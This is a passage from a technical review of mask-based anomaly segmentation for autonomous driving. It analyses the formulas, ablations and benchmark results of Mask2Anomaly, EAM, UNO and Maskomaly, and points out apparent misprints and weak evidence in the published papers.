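B is the reverse of F, with 0 outside the mask and −∞ inside it. Both terms use the same Q, K and V, so the formula needs no new learned weights. It increases computation from about 226 billion to about 258 billion operations per image.

Ordinary cross-attention, which masked attention replaced, also covers the whole image, but with a single softmax. Suppose a query's mask covers 5% of the image and the query matches every location equally well. Cross-attention then gives 5% of the weight to the region inside the mask and 95% to the rest. Global masked attention uses separate softmaxes for the two regions, so the weights in each sum to 1 and both regions count equally despite their difference in size.

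Rai and colleagues compared the three kinds of attention without the other two changes:

| Attention | mIoU on Cityscapes | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 76.43 | 20.30 | 89.35 |
| Masked attention | 77.42 | 10.60 | 89.39 |
| Global masked attention | 80.45 | 32.35 | 25.95 |

Cross-attention can use the background but still has an FPR95 of 89, so access to the background is not enough by itself. With global masked attention, the ResNet-50 network did better than standard networks with larger backbones.

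However, these networks may differ in more than their attention. In a separate table with the same AP figures, the standard network has 44 million trained parameters and the one with global masked attention has 23 million. The second has fewer because Rai and colleagues froze its backbone, which had learned its features from unlabelled images. If both tables describe the same networks, some of the gain could come from the backbone's training. *Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the paper, tests the new attention on two other datasets, where it raised mIoU by only 0.60 points (ADE20K) and 0.75 points (Mapillary Vistas), compared with 3.03 on Cityscapes.

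It is also unclear why the change helps. Rai and colleagues average the attention over all queries and map its opposite, which they call negative attention. With global masked attention, a giraffe stands out in this map at every resolution, which should mean that the queries give it little weight on average. That fits the idea of rejection, but it is hard to reconcile with the original criticism that masked attention gives unknown objects too little weight.

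### A loss on pasted objects

After the ordinary training, Rai and colleagues fine-tune the network on Cityscapes images with COCO objects pasted in, as PEBAL and RbA do. They take the objects from 300 COCO images and train for 4,000 steps. They keep the backbone frozen but tune more than the small mask and class layers, which are the only layers RbA tunes.

The mask contrastive loss is meant to separate known pixels from pasted ones. Let T(x) be the highest class score at a pixel, max_k L_k(x). Rai and colleagues define l_N = −T and state that it should be −1 on known pixels and 0 on unknown ones. The loss is ½·(l_CL)², where

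- l_CL = l_N on known pixels
- l_CL = max(0, m − l_N) on pasted pixels, with the margin m set to 0.75.

As printed, the loss contradicts this aim. On a known pixel it equals ½T², which is smallest when T is 0, so it pushes the network to treat road as unknown. On a pasted pixel it equals ½(0.75 + T)², which is also smallest when T is 0. The "max" has no effect because T is never negative. The printed loss lowers the class scores everywhere, only more strongly on pasted objects. RbA's hinge loss has the same flaw.

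Replacing l_N with 1 + l_N makes the loss work as intended, because 1 + l_N = 1 − T, which is the anomaly score A. The loss on known pixels becomes ½A², which is smallest when A is 0. On pasted pixels it becomes ½·max(0, 0.75 − A)², which reaches zero once A is at least 0.75. The margin of 0.75 is now the lowest anomaly score that a pasted object should get.

The table gives the loss for four values of T:

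| Highest class score T | Known pixel, as printed | Known pixel, corrected | Pasted pixel, as printed | Pasted pixel, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.53 | 0.28 |

Training with the printed version might still work to some extent, because the total loss still includes the usual segmentation losses. These keep the class scores high on known pixels but not on pasted objects.

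A misprint seems more likely. The supplement to the original paper compares the contrastive loss with a binary cross-entropy loss that contains log(l_N). This logarithm is undefined because l_N is never positive, but log(1 + l_N) would make sense. The journal version of *Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2024) prints the contrastive loss unchanged. The README for the released code (shyam671, *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*) gives commands for the two training stages but no formula for the loss, so it doesn't show which version produced the results.

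The evidence for a margin of 0.75 is weak too. Across the six margins that Rai and colleagues tried, FPR95 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found ranged from 9.46 to 14.89 and was lowest at 0.75. When they repeated the tuning with a different random set of 300 COCO images, FPR95 rose from 9.46 to 13.47, so changing the pasted objects had almost as large an effect as changing the margin. Mask2Anomaly's AP barely changed between the two sets (69.41 and 69.19), while DenseHybrid's fell from 56.89 to 47.97.

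### A filter for background regions

The third change happens after the network has produced its anomaly map. It borrows a distinction from panoptic segmentation, a task that divides a scene into "things", which are countable objects such as cars, and "stuff", which is material without a fixed shape, such as sky. Rai and colleagues assume that unknown objects are things and that they often appear on the road. They therefore set the anomaly score to zero wherever the network finds stuff other than road:

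A_refined(x) = R(x) · A(x).

The refinement mask R(x) is 0 in the unwanted regions and 1 elsewhere. In Cityscapes, these regions include vegetation, buildings, sky, pavements, walls, fences, poles and traffic signs, which all count as stuff.

The refinement mask should help mostly near edges, because the anomaly score is already low deep inside a tree or a building. Suppose the vegetation mask has a value of 0.6 near the edge of a tree, and its query gives vegetation a probability of 0.97. The class score is then about 0.58, so the anomaly score is 0.42, which is enough for a false alarm at a low threshold. The refinement mask reduces this score to zero. It doesn't help at a border between a car and the road, because neither is part of the unwanted stuff.

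The printed formula for R(x) again differs from the text. In the formula, R is 1 only where a query has a mask value above 0.5 and gives road or a thing class a probability above 0.95. A giraffe that no mask covers would then get R = 0, and the filter would erase the kind of object the method should find. In the text, R is 0 only on unwanted stuff and 1 everywhere else. This version makes sense because the filter would keep the giraffe.

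Even that version can erase an unknown object if the network classifies it as background. If a deer stands in front of a hedge and the vegetation mask extends over it, the filter sets the deer's score to zero. No useful threshold can then detect the deer, even if its original score was high enough. The same can happen to a suitcase on the pavement or a box that blends into a wall.

The benchmark results limit how often this can happen. If the filter erased more than 5% of a test set's unknown pixels, catching 95% of them would require a threshold of zero, which would count every pixel as unknown and make FPR95 100%. Mask2Anomaly's FPR95 never exceeds 15% on the five main test sets, so the filter must erase at most 5% of the unknown pixels in each. Small objects contain few pixels, though, so the filter could erase several of them completely without crossing that limit. The obstacle track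 scores only pixels on the road, so its results don't cover objects beyond it.

Rai and colleagues tested their assumption by filtering out things instead of stuff. AP fell from 68.95 to 67.04 and FPR95 rose from 24.07 to 39.11. They take this to confirm that unknown objects are likely to be things. But by the same reasoning, an FPR95 below 100% means that the thing masks covered less than 5% of the unknown pixels. The test shows that filtering out things does harm, but it provides little evidence about the rest of those pixels.

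### What each change contributes

The next table shows the results of the ablation, in which Rai and colleagues removed one part at a time, and the result for global masked attention alone. All figures are for the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set.

| Parts in use | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard Mask2Former) | 10.60 | 89.35 |
| Global attention | 32.35 | 25.95 |
| Global attention and refinement mask | 35.05 | 87.11 |
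| Contrastive loss and refinement mask | 57.23 | 31.93 |
| Global attention and contrastive loss | 68.95 | 24.07 |
| All three | 69.41 | 9.46 |

Removing the contrastive loss from the full method lowers AP by 34 points, compared with 12 for global attention and less than 1 for the refinement mask. Training on pasted objects therefore matters most for AP, although Rai and colleagues single out global attention for its effect on this measure. Adding the refinement mask mainly improves FPR95, which falls from 24.07 to 9.46. This makes sense because FPR95 is measured at a low threshold, where many background pixels would count as unknown without the mask.

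The second and third rows are hard to reconcile, because adding the refinement mask to global attention raises AP slightly but increases FPR95 from 25.95 to 87.11. The mask only lowers scores, so if both rows describe the same trained network, FPR95 could rise only because the mask erased unknown pixels. Perhaps background masks cover more of the unknown objects before the network has trained on pasted objects. This doesn't fully explain the result, since erasing more than 5% of unknown pixels should give an FPR95 of 100%. The rows may also come from different training runs, or one of the figures may be wrong. Rai and colleagues do not explain the difference.

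The contrastive loss's effect on FPR95 depends on the configuration it is added to. Rai and colleagues call the loss very important for FPR95, and the drop from 87.11 to 9.46 supports this. When the loss is added to global attention alone, FPR95 falls only from 25.95 to 24.07, although AP more than doubles.

### Results on the benchmarks

In its original comparison, Mask2Anomaly had a higher AP than the earlier methods on three of the five test sets. Both Fishyscapes results here are for the test images, so they differ from the validation figures above.

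| Test set | Mask2Anomaly AP / FPR95 | Earlier method with the highest AP | Its AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly track | 88.7 / 14.60 | Maximised entropy | 85.47 / 15.00 |
| Obstacle track | 93.3 / 0.20 | DenseHybrid | 87.08 / 0.24 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 46.04 / 4.36 | DenseHybrid | 47.06 / 3.97 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 95.20 / 0.82 | PEBAL | 92.38 / 1.73 |
| Road Anomaly | 79.70 / 13.45 | JSRNet | 94.4 / 9.2 |

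JSRNet is a per-pixel method that detects unknown objects by reconstructing parts of the image. Rai and colleagues say that it does exceptionally well on Road Anomaly but fails to generalise. Its AP on the anomaly track is only 33.64, even though the two sets share some images. The large gap suggests that the 94.4 on Road Anomaly may have been measured differently.

The improvement is larger for whole objects than for pixels. Mask2Anomaly reached a mean component F1 of 48.6 on the anomaly track and 69.8 on the obstacle track, compared with 31.1 and 50.7 for DenseHybrid. The tuned RbA scored 60.9 on the obstacle track, even though it has a larger backbone than Mask2Anomaly. RbA had a higher AP on Road Anomaly, at 85.42, and a slightly higher AP on the anomaly track.

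For a more direct comparison, the accepted manuscript of *Mask2Anomaly* includes results for RbA retrained with ResNet-50 and the same data. RbA's AP fell to 70.7 on the anomaly track and 46.0 on the obstacle track. On the original Lost and Found test set of 1,068 images, its component F1 was 0.43. Replacing RbA's scoring function with Mask2Anomaly's raised this to 40.67. Rai and colleagues attribute the low F1 to the tanh function in RbA, but the replacement also takes a maximum over classes instead of a sum, so the test does not show which of the two caused the problem.

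The final network segments the known classes better overall than the standard Mask2Former, with an mIoU of 78.88 on Cityscapes compared with 77.42. Global attention had raised the mIoU to 80.45, so the tuning with pasted objects lowered it by 1.57 points, far more than RbA's lighter tuning did. The change from the standard network varied widely between classes. Overlap for trucks rose from 58.7 to 79.6, which by itself adds 1.1 points to the mean over 19 classes, while overlap for riders fell from 69.3 to 62.7.

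These mIoU figures do not include the mistakes the anomaly detector makes when it labels known pixels as unknown. The longer version of the paper measures the effect of these mistakes on StreetHazards, a set of computer-generated street scenes, using a network with a Swin-B backbone. With the detector's threshold set to catch 95% of unknown pixels, counting these mistakes lowered the network's mIoU from 72.3 to 59.8. This drop of 12.5 points was smaller than DenseHybrid's 17.2, from 63.0 to 45.8.

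The published failure cases include tiny objects that the network misses and a pothole that it marks as unknown. The network also misses trailers and carriages because they look like cars or buses, and darkness and bad weather cause further errors.

### Separating individual unknown objects

An anomaly map shows which pixels are unknown but not whether two neighbouring patches belong to one animal or two. The longer version therefore extends the method to open-set panoptic segmentation, in which the network must outline each unknown object separately while still segmenting the known classes. Rai and colleagues assume that every unknown object is countable, that no object is both known and unknown, and that unknown objects lie in the background left over by the known classes.

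The background score at a pixel is

B(x) = 1 − max_n [max_k P_n(k) · M_n(x)],

where n runs over the masks of known classes. It is high where no single mask makes a strong claim to the pixel. The method then looks for objects in four steps:

1. It divides the background into connected patches.
2. It measures how much each patch overlaps with each of the network's masks.
3. Where a patch overlaps strongly with a mask, it computes the entropy of that mask's class scores, once for the stuff classes and once for the thing classes. Entropy is high when the scores are spread evenly and low when one class dominates.
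4. If the entropy is higher for stuff than for things, it marks the patch as an unknown object.

The last step treats a clearer preference among the thing classes as a sign that the patch is an object. For example, a strange animal might resemble a horse more than the other thing classes, without resembling any particular kind of background.

Rai and colleagues tested this on COCO with the labels of some object classes removed. With 5%, 10% and 20% of the classes removed, Mask2Anomaly's panoptic quality on the unknown objects was 24.3, 19.7 and 14.6, compared with 23.1, 17.9 and 11.3 for the strongest earlier method in the comparison. RbA, also with a ResNet-50 backbone, reached 24.8 with 20% removed, but the journal manuscript's panoptic comparison does not include it. Without the search for patches, Mask2Anomaly's score with 20% removed fell by more than a third, from 14.6 to 9.1. Removing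 global attention as well lowered it only to 9.0.

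## EAM: judging the uncertainty of each mask and combining the judgements

RbA and Mask2Anomaly both use the class scores L_k(x), which do not show whether a middling score comes from a weak mask or an unclear label. Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023), in *On Advantages of Mask-level Recognition for Outlier-aware Segmentation*, therefore score each mask first and then add up the results. They call this EAM, short for "ensemble over anomaly scores of mask-wide predictions".

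### One score for each mask

EAM takes the highest known-class probability of each query and reverses its sign. A mask with a confident known label scores close to −1, and a mask labelled no-object scores close to 0. At each pixel, EAM adds up these scores, weighted by the mask values:

EAM(x) = −Σ_n M_n(x) · max_k P_n(k), with k running over the known classes only.

As with RbA, the highest possible score is 0. A pixel scores close to 0 if no mask covers it or if only no-object masks do.

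Suppose two masks cover a pixel on the border between a car and the road. The car mask has a value of 0.6 there, and its query gives car a probability of 0.95. The road mask has a value of 0.5, and its query gives road a probability of 0.98. The rest of each query's probability goes to no-object. Then

EAM(x) = −(0.6 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.98) = −1.06.

A pixel in the middle of the car, with a mask value of 0.99, would score −0.94. EAM therefore scores the border as at least as familiar as the car itself.

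Grcić and colleagues also test the reverse order, AEM, which adds up the masks class by class and then negates the largest class score. At the border pixel, the class scores are 0.57 for car and 0.49 for road, so AEM is −0.57, and a low enough threshold would flag the pixel. AEM is the maximum-logit score applied to Mask2Former, and it ranks pixels in the same order as Mask2Anomaly's score.

RbA also adds up the masks class by class, then applies tanh and sums over the classes. Without the tanh, this order would make no difference, because RbA would equal −Σ_n M_n(x) · Σ_k P_n(k). Apart from the tanh, then, EAM differs from RbA only in counting each mask's most likely class instead of all its known classes. Three quantities always come in the same order:

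max_k L_k(x) ≤ Σ_n M_n(x) · max_k P_n(k) ≤ Σ_k L_k(x).

The first and second are AEM and EAM without their minus signs, and the third is the total RbA would use without tanh.

The choice matters for objects that resemble two known classes, such as the tractor that RbA tends to miss. The next table uses the same invented class scores as the earlier comparison, but also gives the masks that produce them. A less negative number means the pixel looks more anomalous.

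| Pixel | Masks that cover it | AEM | EAM | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a car | One full mask, certainly car | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.76 |
| Border between car and road | Two masks with value 0.5, each with a certain label | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.92 |
| Tractor, one mask | One full mask, car 0.5 and truck 0.4 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.84 |
| Tractor, two masks | Car mask with value 0.5, truck mask with value 0.4, both with certain labels | −0.50 | −0.90 | −0.84 |

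EAM is the only one of the three scores that ranks the one-mask tractor as more anomalous than both the border and the car. In the last row, the same uncertainty is split between two weak masks, and most of this advantage disappears. Nayal and colleagues found that a single query makes most of the confident predictions for each class, so the two-mask case may be common. Grcić and colleagues do not measure how often each case occurs.

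Calling EAM a measure of uncertainty is also slightly misleading, because even a very uncertain mask makes a pixel look more familiar. Two masks that fully cover a pixel, each with a top class probability of 0.5, give it a score of −1, the same as one such mask whose label is certain. Like RbA, EAM measures the evidence for known classes and marks a pixel as unknown when there is little.

### Which part of the score matters

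Grcić and colleagues compared EAM with several alternatives, using a Mask2Former with the large Swin-L backbone, trained only on Cityscapes. One alternative uses only the mask values (−max_n M_n(x)) and ignores the labels. Another finds the mask with the highest value at the pixel and uses only its label. The per-pixel baseline keeps the backbone but replaces the mask decoder with an ordinary pixel classifier. These are the AP figures on the Fishyscapes validation sets:

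| Score | Lost and Found | Static |
|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel network, best of four scores | 4.1 | 16.4 |
| Mask values only | 30.9 | 30.2 |
| Label of the strongest mask only | 3.5 | 44.4 |
| AEM (combine masks, then score) | 51.2 | 86.2 |
| EAM (score masks, then combine) | 52.0 | 87.3 |

Most of the gain comes from using masks and their labels together. The per-pixel network segmented the known classes almost as well, with an mIoU of 83.2 against 83.5, so poor segmentation in general does not explain its low AP.

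The order of operations matters much less. Scoring the masks first raised AP by about one point on Static and on Lost and Found, and lowered it by 0.2 points on Road Anomaly. It lowered FPR95 on all three, from 28.0 to 20.5 on Lost and Found, from 3.5 to 2.1 on Static and from 15.3 to 13.4 on Road Anomaly. Fewer false alarms at borders would have this effect, and the two example scenes that Grcić and colleagues show have weaker responses there, but they give no separate figures for border pixels.

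The two partial scores fail for different reasons. On Lost and Found, almost all known pixels had a high value in at least one mask, but so did one group of unknown pixels, while the other group had low values. A score that ignores labels therefore classifies many unknown objects as known. A score that uses only the strongest mask's label can fail on objects that no mask covers. The road mask may still have the highest value on a small uncovered box, even if that value is tiny, and the box then counts as road. This may be why the label-only score did so badly on Lost and Found, where most objects are very small.

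EAM's performance also depends heavily on network size. On Lost and Found, AP was 20.8 with ResNet-50, 31.5 with the large convolutional backbone ConvNeXt-L, and 52.0 with Swin-L. Raising the number of masks from 19 to 100 increased AP from 33.5 to 52.0, but mIoU only from 82.8 to 83.5.

Grcić and colleagues report an FPR95 of 22.7 with ResNet-50, whereas Rai and colleagues measured 89.35 for a standard Mask2Former with the same backbone on the same validation set, a result that led them to redesign the network. The two groups used different scores, but with Swin-L, switching from Rai and colleagues' score to EAM lowered FPR95 by only 7.5 points. Differences in training probably explain much of the remaining gap, which weakens the case that standard masked attention caused the high FPR95.

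### Keeping masks off pasted objects

EAM works without outlier exposure but gets its best results with it. Grcić and colleagues paste objects from ADE20K into road images and label their pixels as void, so no true mask contains them. If the road mask spreads over a pasted sofa, the ordinary mask loss penalises it. RbA and Mask2Anomaly each need an extra loss term for pasted objects, while EAM needs no change to the loss or the network. A standard per-pixel network cannot learn from pasted objects in this way, because its loss skips void pixels.

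The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this as using the network's extra void class, the no-object class. However, the training only pushes masks with known labels away from the sofa. It does not require any query to outline the sofa and label it no-object. If a leftover no-object mask still covers the sofa, EAM barely changes, because that mask's highest known-class probability is close to zero.

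This fine-tuning takes 2,000 steps. The following table gives the results on the test sets, as AP / FPR95:

| Test set | EAM without outlier exposure | EAM with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly track | 76.3 / 93.9 | 93.8 / 4.1 |
| Obstacle track | 66.9 / 17.9 | 92.9 / 0.5 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 9.4 / 41.5 | 63.5 / 39.2 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 76.0 / 10.1 | 93.6 / 1.2 |

The rise from 76.3 to 93.8 on the anomaly track may not come from outlier exposure alone, because the two networks also differ in their ordinary training. The first was trained only on Cityscapes, while the second was also trained on Mapillary Vistas before the fine-tuning. Grcić and colleagues say that training only on Cityscapes probably hurts results on SegmentMeIfYouCan, whose images look very different. A network trained on both datasets but without pasted objects would separate the two effects, but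 they do not report one for this track.

With outlier exposure, EAM had the highest AP in their comparison on all four test sets. Without it, EAM's AP on Lost and Found was far below the 51.8 of an earlier method that learns from generated outliers. Between the Lost and Found validation and test images, EAM's AP fell from 52.0 to 9.4 without outlier exposure and from 81.5 to 63.5 with it. With outlier exposure, FPR95 also rose from 4.2 to 39.2. Grcić and colleagues do not explain the gap, but it is a reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from the 100 validation images, including those from the ablations above.

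They also varied what they pasted. The generated patches below come from a normalizing flow (a type of model that can create new images) trained only on images of known classes. All figures are AP / FPR95, and the Fishyscapes figures are for the validation sets.

| Pasted material | Road Anomaly | Lost and Found | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.7 / 13.4 | 52.0 / 20.5 | 87.3 / 2.1 |
| Square patches from other road images | 69.7 / 8.8 | 77.0 / 10.1 | 95.8 / 0.7 |
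| Generated patches | 68.9 / 8.4 | 80.6 / 4.5 | 91.9 / 0.9 |
| ADE20K objects | 69.4 / 7.7 | 81.5 / 4.2 | 96.0 / 0.3 |

Square patches of ordinary street gave most of the AP gain on Fishyscapes, although they contain nothing new to the network. EAM's training may therefore teach the network to exclude from its masks whatever does not fit its surroundings, more than it teaches the network what unknown objects look like. Some of the gain over the first row could again come from Mapillary. The choice of material mattered more for FPR95 on Lost and Found, which was more than twice as high with street patches as with ADE20K objects.

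Grcić and colleagues also tested EAM on panoptic segmentation of COCO, using a ResNet-50 backbone and leaving 20% of the object classes unlabelled. Panoptic quality on these unknown classes was 13.2 with EAM and 11.3 with AEM. AEM's score only matched that of the older method, which RbA later beat by a wide margin. The unlabelled classes, which included cats and bicycles, still appeared in the training images as void pixels. The network had therefore already learned to keep its masks off these objects, which makes the test easier than one with objects it has never seen.

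### Adding a class for unknown objects

A later method from the same group, UNO ("uncertainty and negative objectness"), combines rejection with a learned class for unknown objects. Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024) present it in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*.

UNO gives each query one more possible label, U, for pasted objects. The no-object class could not easily take this role, because it is already the target of every unmatched query in ordinary images. A query now divides its probability between 19 known classes, U and no-object. The probability of U is the "negative objectness", and the score is

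UNO(x) = Σ_n M_n(x) · (P_n(U) − max_k P_n(k)).

The second term is EAM's score. The first adds positive evidence that a mask contains something like the pasted objects. DenseHybrid also combines a learned outlier term with a known-class term, but for single pixels rather than masks.

In the giraffe example, EAM and UNO are both 0 if no mask covers the animal. Suppose instead that a mask with value 0.95 covers it (the numbers are invented). If the query's class probabilities are 0.9 for U and 0.05 for person, EAM is −0.05 but UNO is +0.81. If they are 0.35 for U and 0.6 for person, EAM is −0.57 and UNO is −0.24. The new class can thus partly offset a mistaken known label.

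Delić and colleagues use the same backbone, street datasets and number of fine-tuning steps as for EAM with outlier exposure, and they also paste ADE20K objects. This makes the comparison between the two methods unusually direct. A second version of UNO replaces the ADE20K objects with patches from a normalizing flow, which trains together with the network to generate patches that resemble road images but leave the network undecided between the known classes. The test results are again AP / FPR95:

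| Test set | EAM, ADE20K objects | UNO, ADE20K objects | UNO, generated patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly track | 93.8 / 4.1 | 96.3 / 2.0 | 96.1 / 2.3 |
| Obstacle track | 92.9 / 0.5 | 93.2 / 0.2 | 89.0 / 0.6 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 63.5 / 39.2 | 74.8 / 2.7 | 56.4 / 55.1 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 93.6 / 1.2 | 95.8 / 0.3 | 91.1 / 1.5 |

With ADE20K objects, UNO improved on EAM everywhere, most of all on Lost and Found. On Road Anomaly, AP rose from 69.4 to 88.5, while FPR95 hardly changed (7.7 and 7.4). Segmentation of the known classes did not get worse, with an mIoU of 83.7 against 83.5.

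### Rejecting known classes or recognising an unknown one

A rejection score is high because evidence for the known classes is missing. By this definition, EAM remains a rejection method after outlier exposure, since its formula contains only known-class probabilities. UNO combines rejection with recognition of a learned class, U. It gives an object that no mask covers a score of at most 0, so a threshold above 0 flags only objects that the network recognises as U, while a threshold below 0 can also flag objects that no mask covers.

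Delić and colleagues tested the two terms separately, with these results (AP / FPR95, validation sets for Fishyscapes):

| Training material and score | Lost and Found | Static | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K objects, rejection term | 74.1 / 4.5 | 72.1 / 1.5 | 66.2 / 8.0 |
| ADE20K objects, learned class | 69.0 / 1.6 | 92.6 / 0.14 | 80.4 / 19.8 |
| ADE20K objects, both | 81.8 / 1.3 | 98.0 / 0.04 | 88.5 / 7.4 |
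| Generated patches, rejection term | 71.9 / 8.0 | 95.7 / 0.5 | 70.4 / 9.4 |
| Generated patches, learned class | 26.6 / 91.1 | 73.9 / 61.1 | 54.2 / 72.3 |
| Generated patches, both | 74.5 / 6.9 | 96.9 / 0.1 | 82.4 / 9.2 |

With generated patches, UNO still relies mainly on rejection, because the learned class misses many real objects. With ADE20K objects, the learned class has the higher AP on two of the three sets, but leaving out rejection still raises FPR95 on Road Anomaly from 7.4 to 19.8. The two terms also make different mistakes. In the example images, the rejection term raises false alarms at borders between known classes, while the learned class marks some known objects as unknown. Among unknown pixels, the correlation between the terms was at most 0.27.

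The choice of pasted material matters more with the explicit class. When Delić and colleagues pasted crops of ordinary road scenes, UNO's FPR95 on Lost and Found was 62.5, compared with 10.1 for EAM with similar patches. On Road Anomaly, though, UNO reached an AP of 86.5 with the crops, almost as good as with ADE20K objects.

A learned class might only memorise the kinds of object it was trained on. To test this, Delić and colleagues fine-tuned a network with only pasted pieces of sea, then pasted either sea or chairs into 100 Cityscapes validation images. The learned class reached an AP of 95.4 on sea and 76.2 on chairs. The rejection term reached 59.5 and 51.3, and the full score reached 96.7 and 82.3. Adding rejection therefore helped more on the unfamiliar chairs (6.1 points) than on sea (1.3), as Delić and colleagues expected.

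Yet the learned class did better than rejection even on chairs, which look nothing like sea. The chairs and the sea had both been cut out and pasted into a street, so the network may have learned to recognise traces of pasting. Repeating the test with chairs photographed on roads would show how much of the 76.2 depends on those traces.

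## Maskomaly: using masks that already fall on unknown objects

UNO learns to recognise unknown objects by training an extra class on pasted ones. In *Maskomaly*, Ackermann, Sakaridis and Yu (2023) look for similar positive evidence in a network given only ordinary training on Cityscapes. They claim that some Mask2Former queries already produce masks that fall on unknown objects. Standard inference discards these masks because their queries give the no-object class the highest score.

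The masks of unmatched queries do not affect the training loss, so they can cover anything. Because some queries clearly specialise in known classes, Ackermann and colleagues suspected that others might specialise in unknown objects. On Cityscapes, they found queries that predicted a single class with a probability of about 0.9 or more in over 90% of cases. The evidence that some queries also specialise in unknown objects comes from tests on labelled images.

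### Two scores and how they combine

Maskomaly does not change the network's weights. For each pixel, it computes a rejection score, which is high when no known-class mask covers the pixel, and an acceptance score, which is high when a selected mask does.

The rejection score uses only queries whose most likely label is a known class with a probability of at least 0.3:

reject(x) = 1 − max_n [M_n(x) · max_k P_n(k)].

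This score keeps only the strongest evidence from any one mask, whereas EAM adds up the evidence from all masks. A pixel on the border between a car and the road, where both masks have a value of 0.5, therefore gets a rejection score of about 0.5. To prevent false alarms there, Maskomaly lowers the score to 0.001 wherever two known-class masks both exceed 0.1.

Ackermann and colleagues argue that the exact limit matters little, because most mask values are close to 0 or 1. On Road Anomaly, 93% of the values in confidently labelled masks were at most 0.1, and 80% of the rest were at least 0.9, which leaves about 1.4% in between.

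The border rule cannot distinguish a border from an object that two known classes weakly match. The hypothetical tractor from the earlier comparison has a car mask of 0.5 and a truck mask of 0.4. Its rejection score would be 0.5 without the rule, but the rule reduces it to 0.001, so Maskomaly misses the tractor, as RbA does.

Rejection fails when known-class masks spread over unknown objects, which Ackermann and colleagues found to be common on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. The acceptance score is meant to help in such cases:

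accept(x) = max_n [M_n(x) · P_n(∅)], with n running over the selected queries only.

These queries are difficult to select. Among the many queries with a high no-object probability, some outline real objects and others produce noise, and Ackermann and colleagues could not reliably tell them apart from the class probabilities. They therefore measured how well each query's mask overlapped with the labelled unknown objects in the SegmentMeIfYouCan validation images, and kept every query with an average overlap above 0.25. According to *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, which later extended the method, the original code uses four queries, numbers 31, 32, 49 and 83.

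The final anomaly score is a weighted average:

score(x) = 0.6 · reject(x) + 0.4 · accept(x).

Suppose a selected mask has a value of 0.8 at two pixels, and its query gives no-object a probability of 0.7. Acceptance is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 at both pixels. At the first pixel, a car mask has a value of 0.9 and its query gives car a probability of 0.95, so rejection is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. The final score is 0.6 × 0.145 + 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.31. At the second pixel, the strongest known-class mask has a value of 0.1 and its query gives that class a probability of 0.9, so rejection is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. The final score is 0.6 × 0.91 + 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.77.

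Now suppose two known-class masks each have a value of 0.12 at the second pixel. The border rule cuts rejection to 0.001 and the final score to 0.22, which is lower than the score at the pixel the car mask almost fully covers.

Ackermann and colleagues justify a weight above 0.5 on rejection by noting that most pixels are normal. But this weight gives rejection more influence than acceptance whether rejection is high or low. If rejection is 1 and acceptance is 0, the score is 0.6; if the values are reversed, it is 0.4. With these weights, an object can never score above 0.6 without a selected mask on it. In some of their example images, they use a threshold of 0.9, which requires an acceptance score of at least 0.75.

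Some queries respond to ground surfaces that Cityscapes labels ambiguously, and the usual test can leave these queries out of the known-class set. Ackermann and colleagues add them by hand, choosing them by their overlap with street predictions on the same validation images.

Such additions have a limited effect through the formula alone. A query fails the usual test if no-object is its most likely label or if its top known-class probability is below 0.3. In either case, no known class can have a probability above 0.5, so the query's mask cannot lower rejection below 0.5. The border rule can have a much larger effect because it cuts rejection to 0.001 wherever a ground mask overlaps with another known-class mask.

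### What each part adds

Ackermann and colleagues tested the parts on Road Anomaly and two of the combinations on the test images of the anomaly track. Their baseline looks only at the strongest mask at each pixel. It uses the mask value as the anomaly score if the mask's label is no-object, and one minus that value otherwise. The table gives AP / FPR95:

| Parts in use | Road Anomaly | Anomaly track |
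|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.6 / 54.4 | Not reported |
| Acceptance | 46.0 / 26.3 | Not reported |
| Rejection | 45.3 / 19.3 | Not reported |
| Rejection and border rule | 45.5 / 15.7 | 58.4 / 23.4 |
| Rejection, border rule and acceptance | 63.2 / 14.8 | Not reported |
| All of these and the ground queries | 70.9 / 11.9 | 93.4 / 6.9 |

The acceptance score alone has about the same AP as rejection. A handful of masks that ordinary segmentation discards can therefore rank unknown pixels about as well as all the known-class masks together, which is good evidence for the central claim. The two scores must also make different mistakes, since adding acceptance to rejection and the border rule raises AP by almost 18 points. The border rule barely changes AP but lowers FPR95 from 19.3 to 15.7.

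On the anomaly track, AP rises by 35 points between the two reported combinations. The second combination adds both acceptance and the ground queries, so the table does not show how much each contributed.

The number of selected masks matters, although Ackermann and colleagues call the method robust to this choice. They ranked the queries by overlap on the validation images, then measured results on Road Anomaly with each number of top queries from one to 16. AP was highest with a single mask, at 80.8, and FPR95 was lowest with nine, at 10.37. Their default setting is about 10 points of AP below the best one, but the 80.8 is not a fair test result because finding it required the Road Anomaly labels.

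Ackermann and colleagues also looked for such masks in all the semantic segmentation versions of Mask2Former available to them. Networks with ResNet-101, Swin-S, Swin-B and Swin-L backbones each had masks that overlapped with unknown objects by more than 40% on the validation images. They conclude that large enough backbones learn these masks implicitly. The overlaps are probably a little too high, since the best of many masks on a few images may have scored well partly by chance. The test results with Swin-L are stronger evidence, because the test images weren't used to select the masks.

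### Results

On the anomaly track, Maskomaly performed nearly as well as methods trained on pasted objects. The first three rows show networks trained only on Cityscapes.

| Method | Extra training data | AP | FPR95 | Mean component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maskomaly | None | 93.4 | 6.9 | 49.9 |
| RbA | None | 86.1 | 15.9 | 42.0 |
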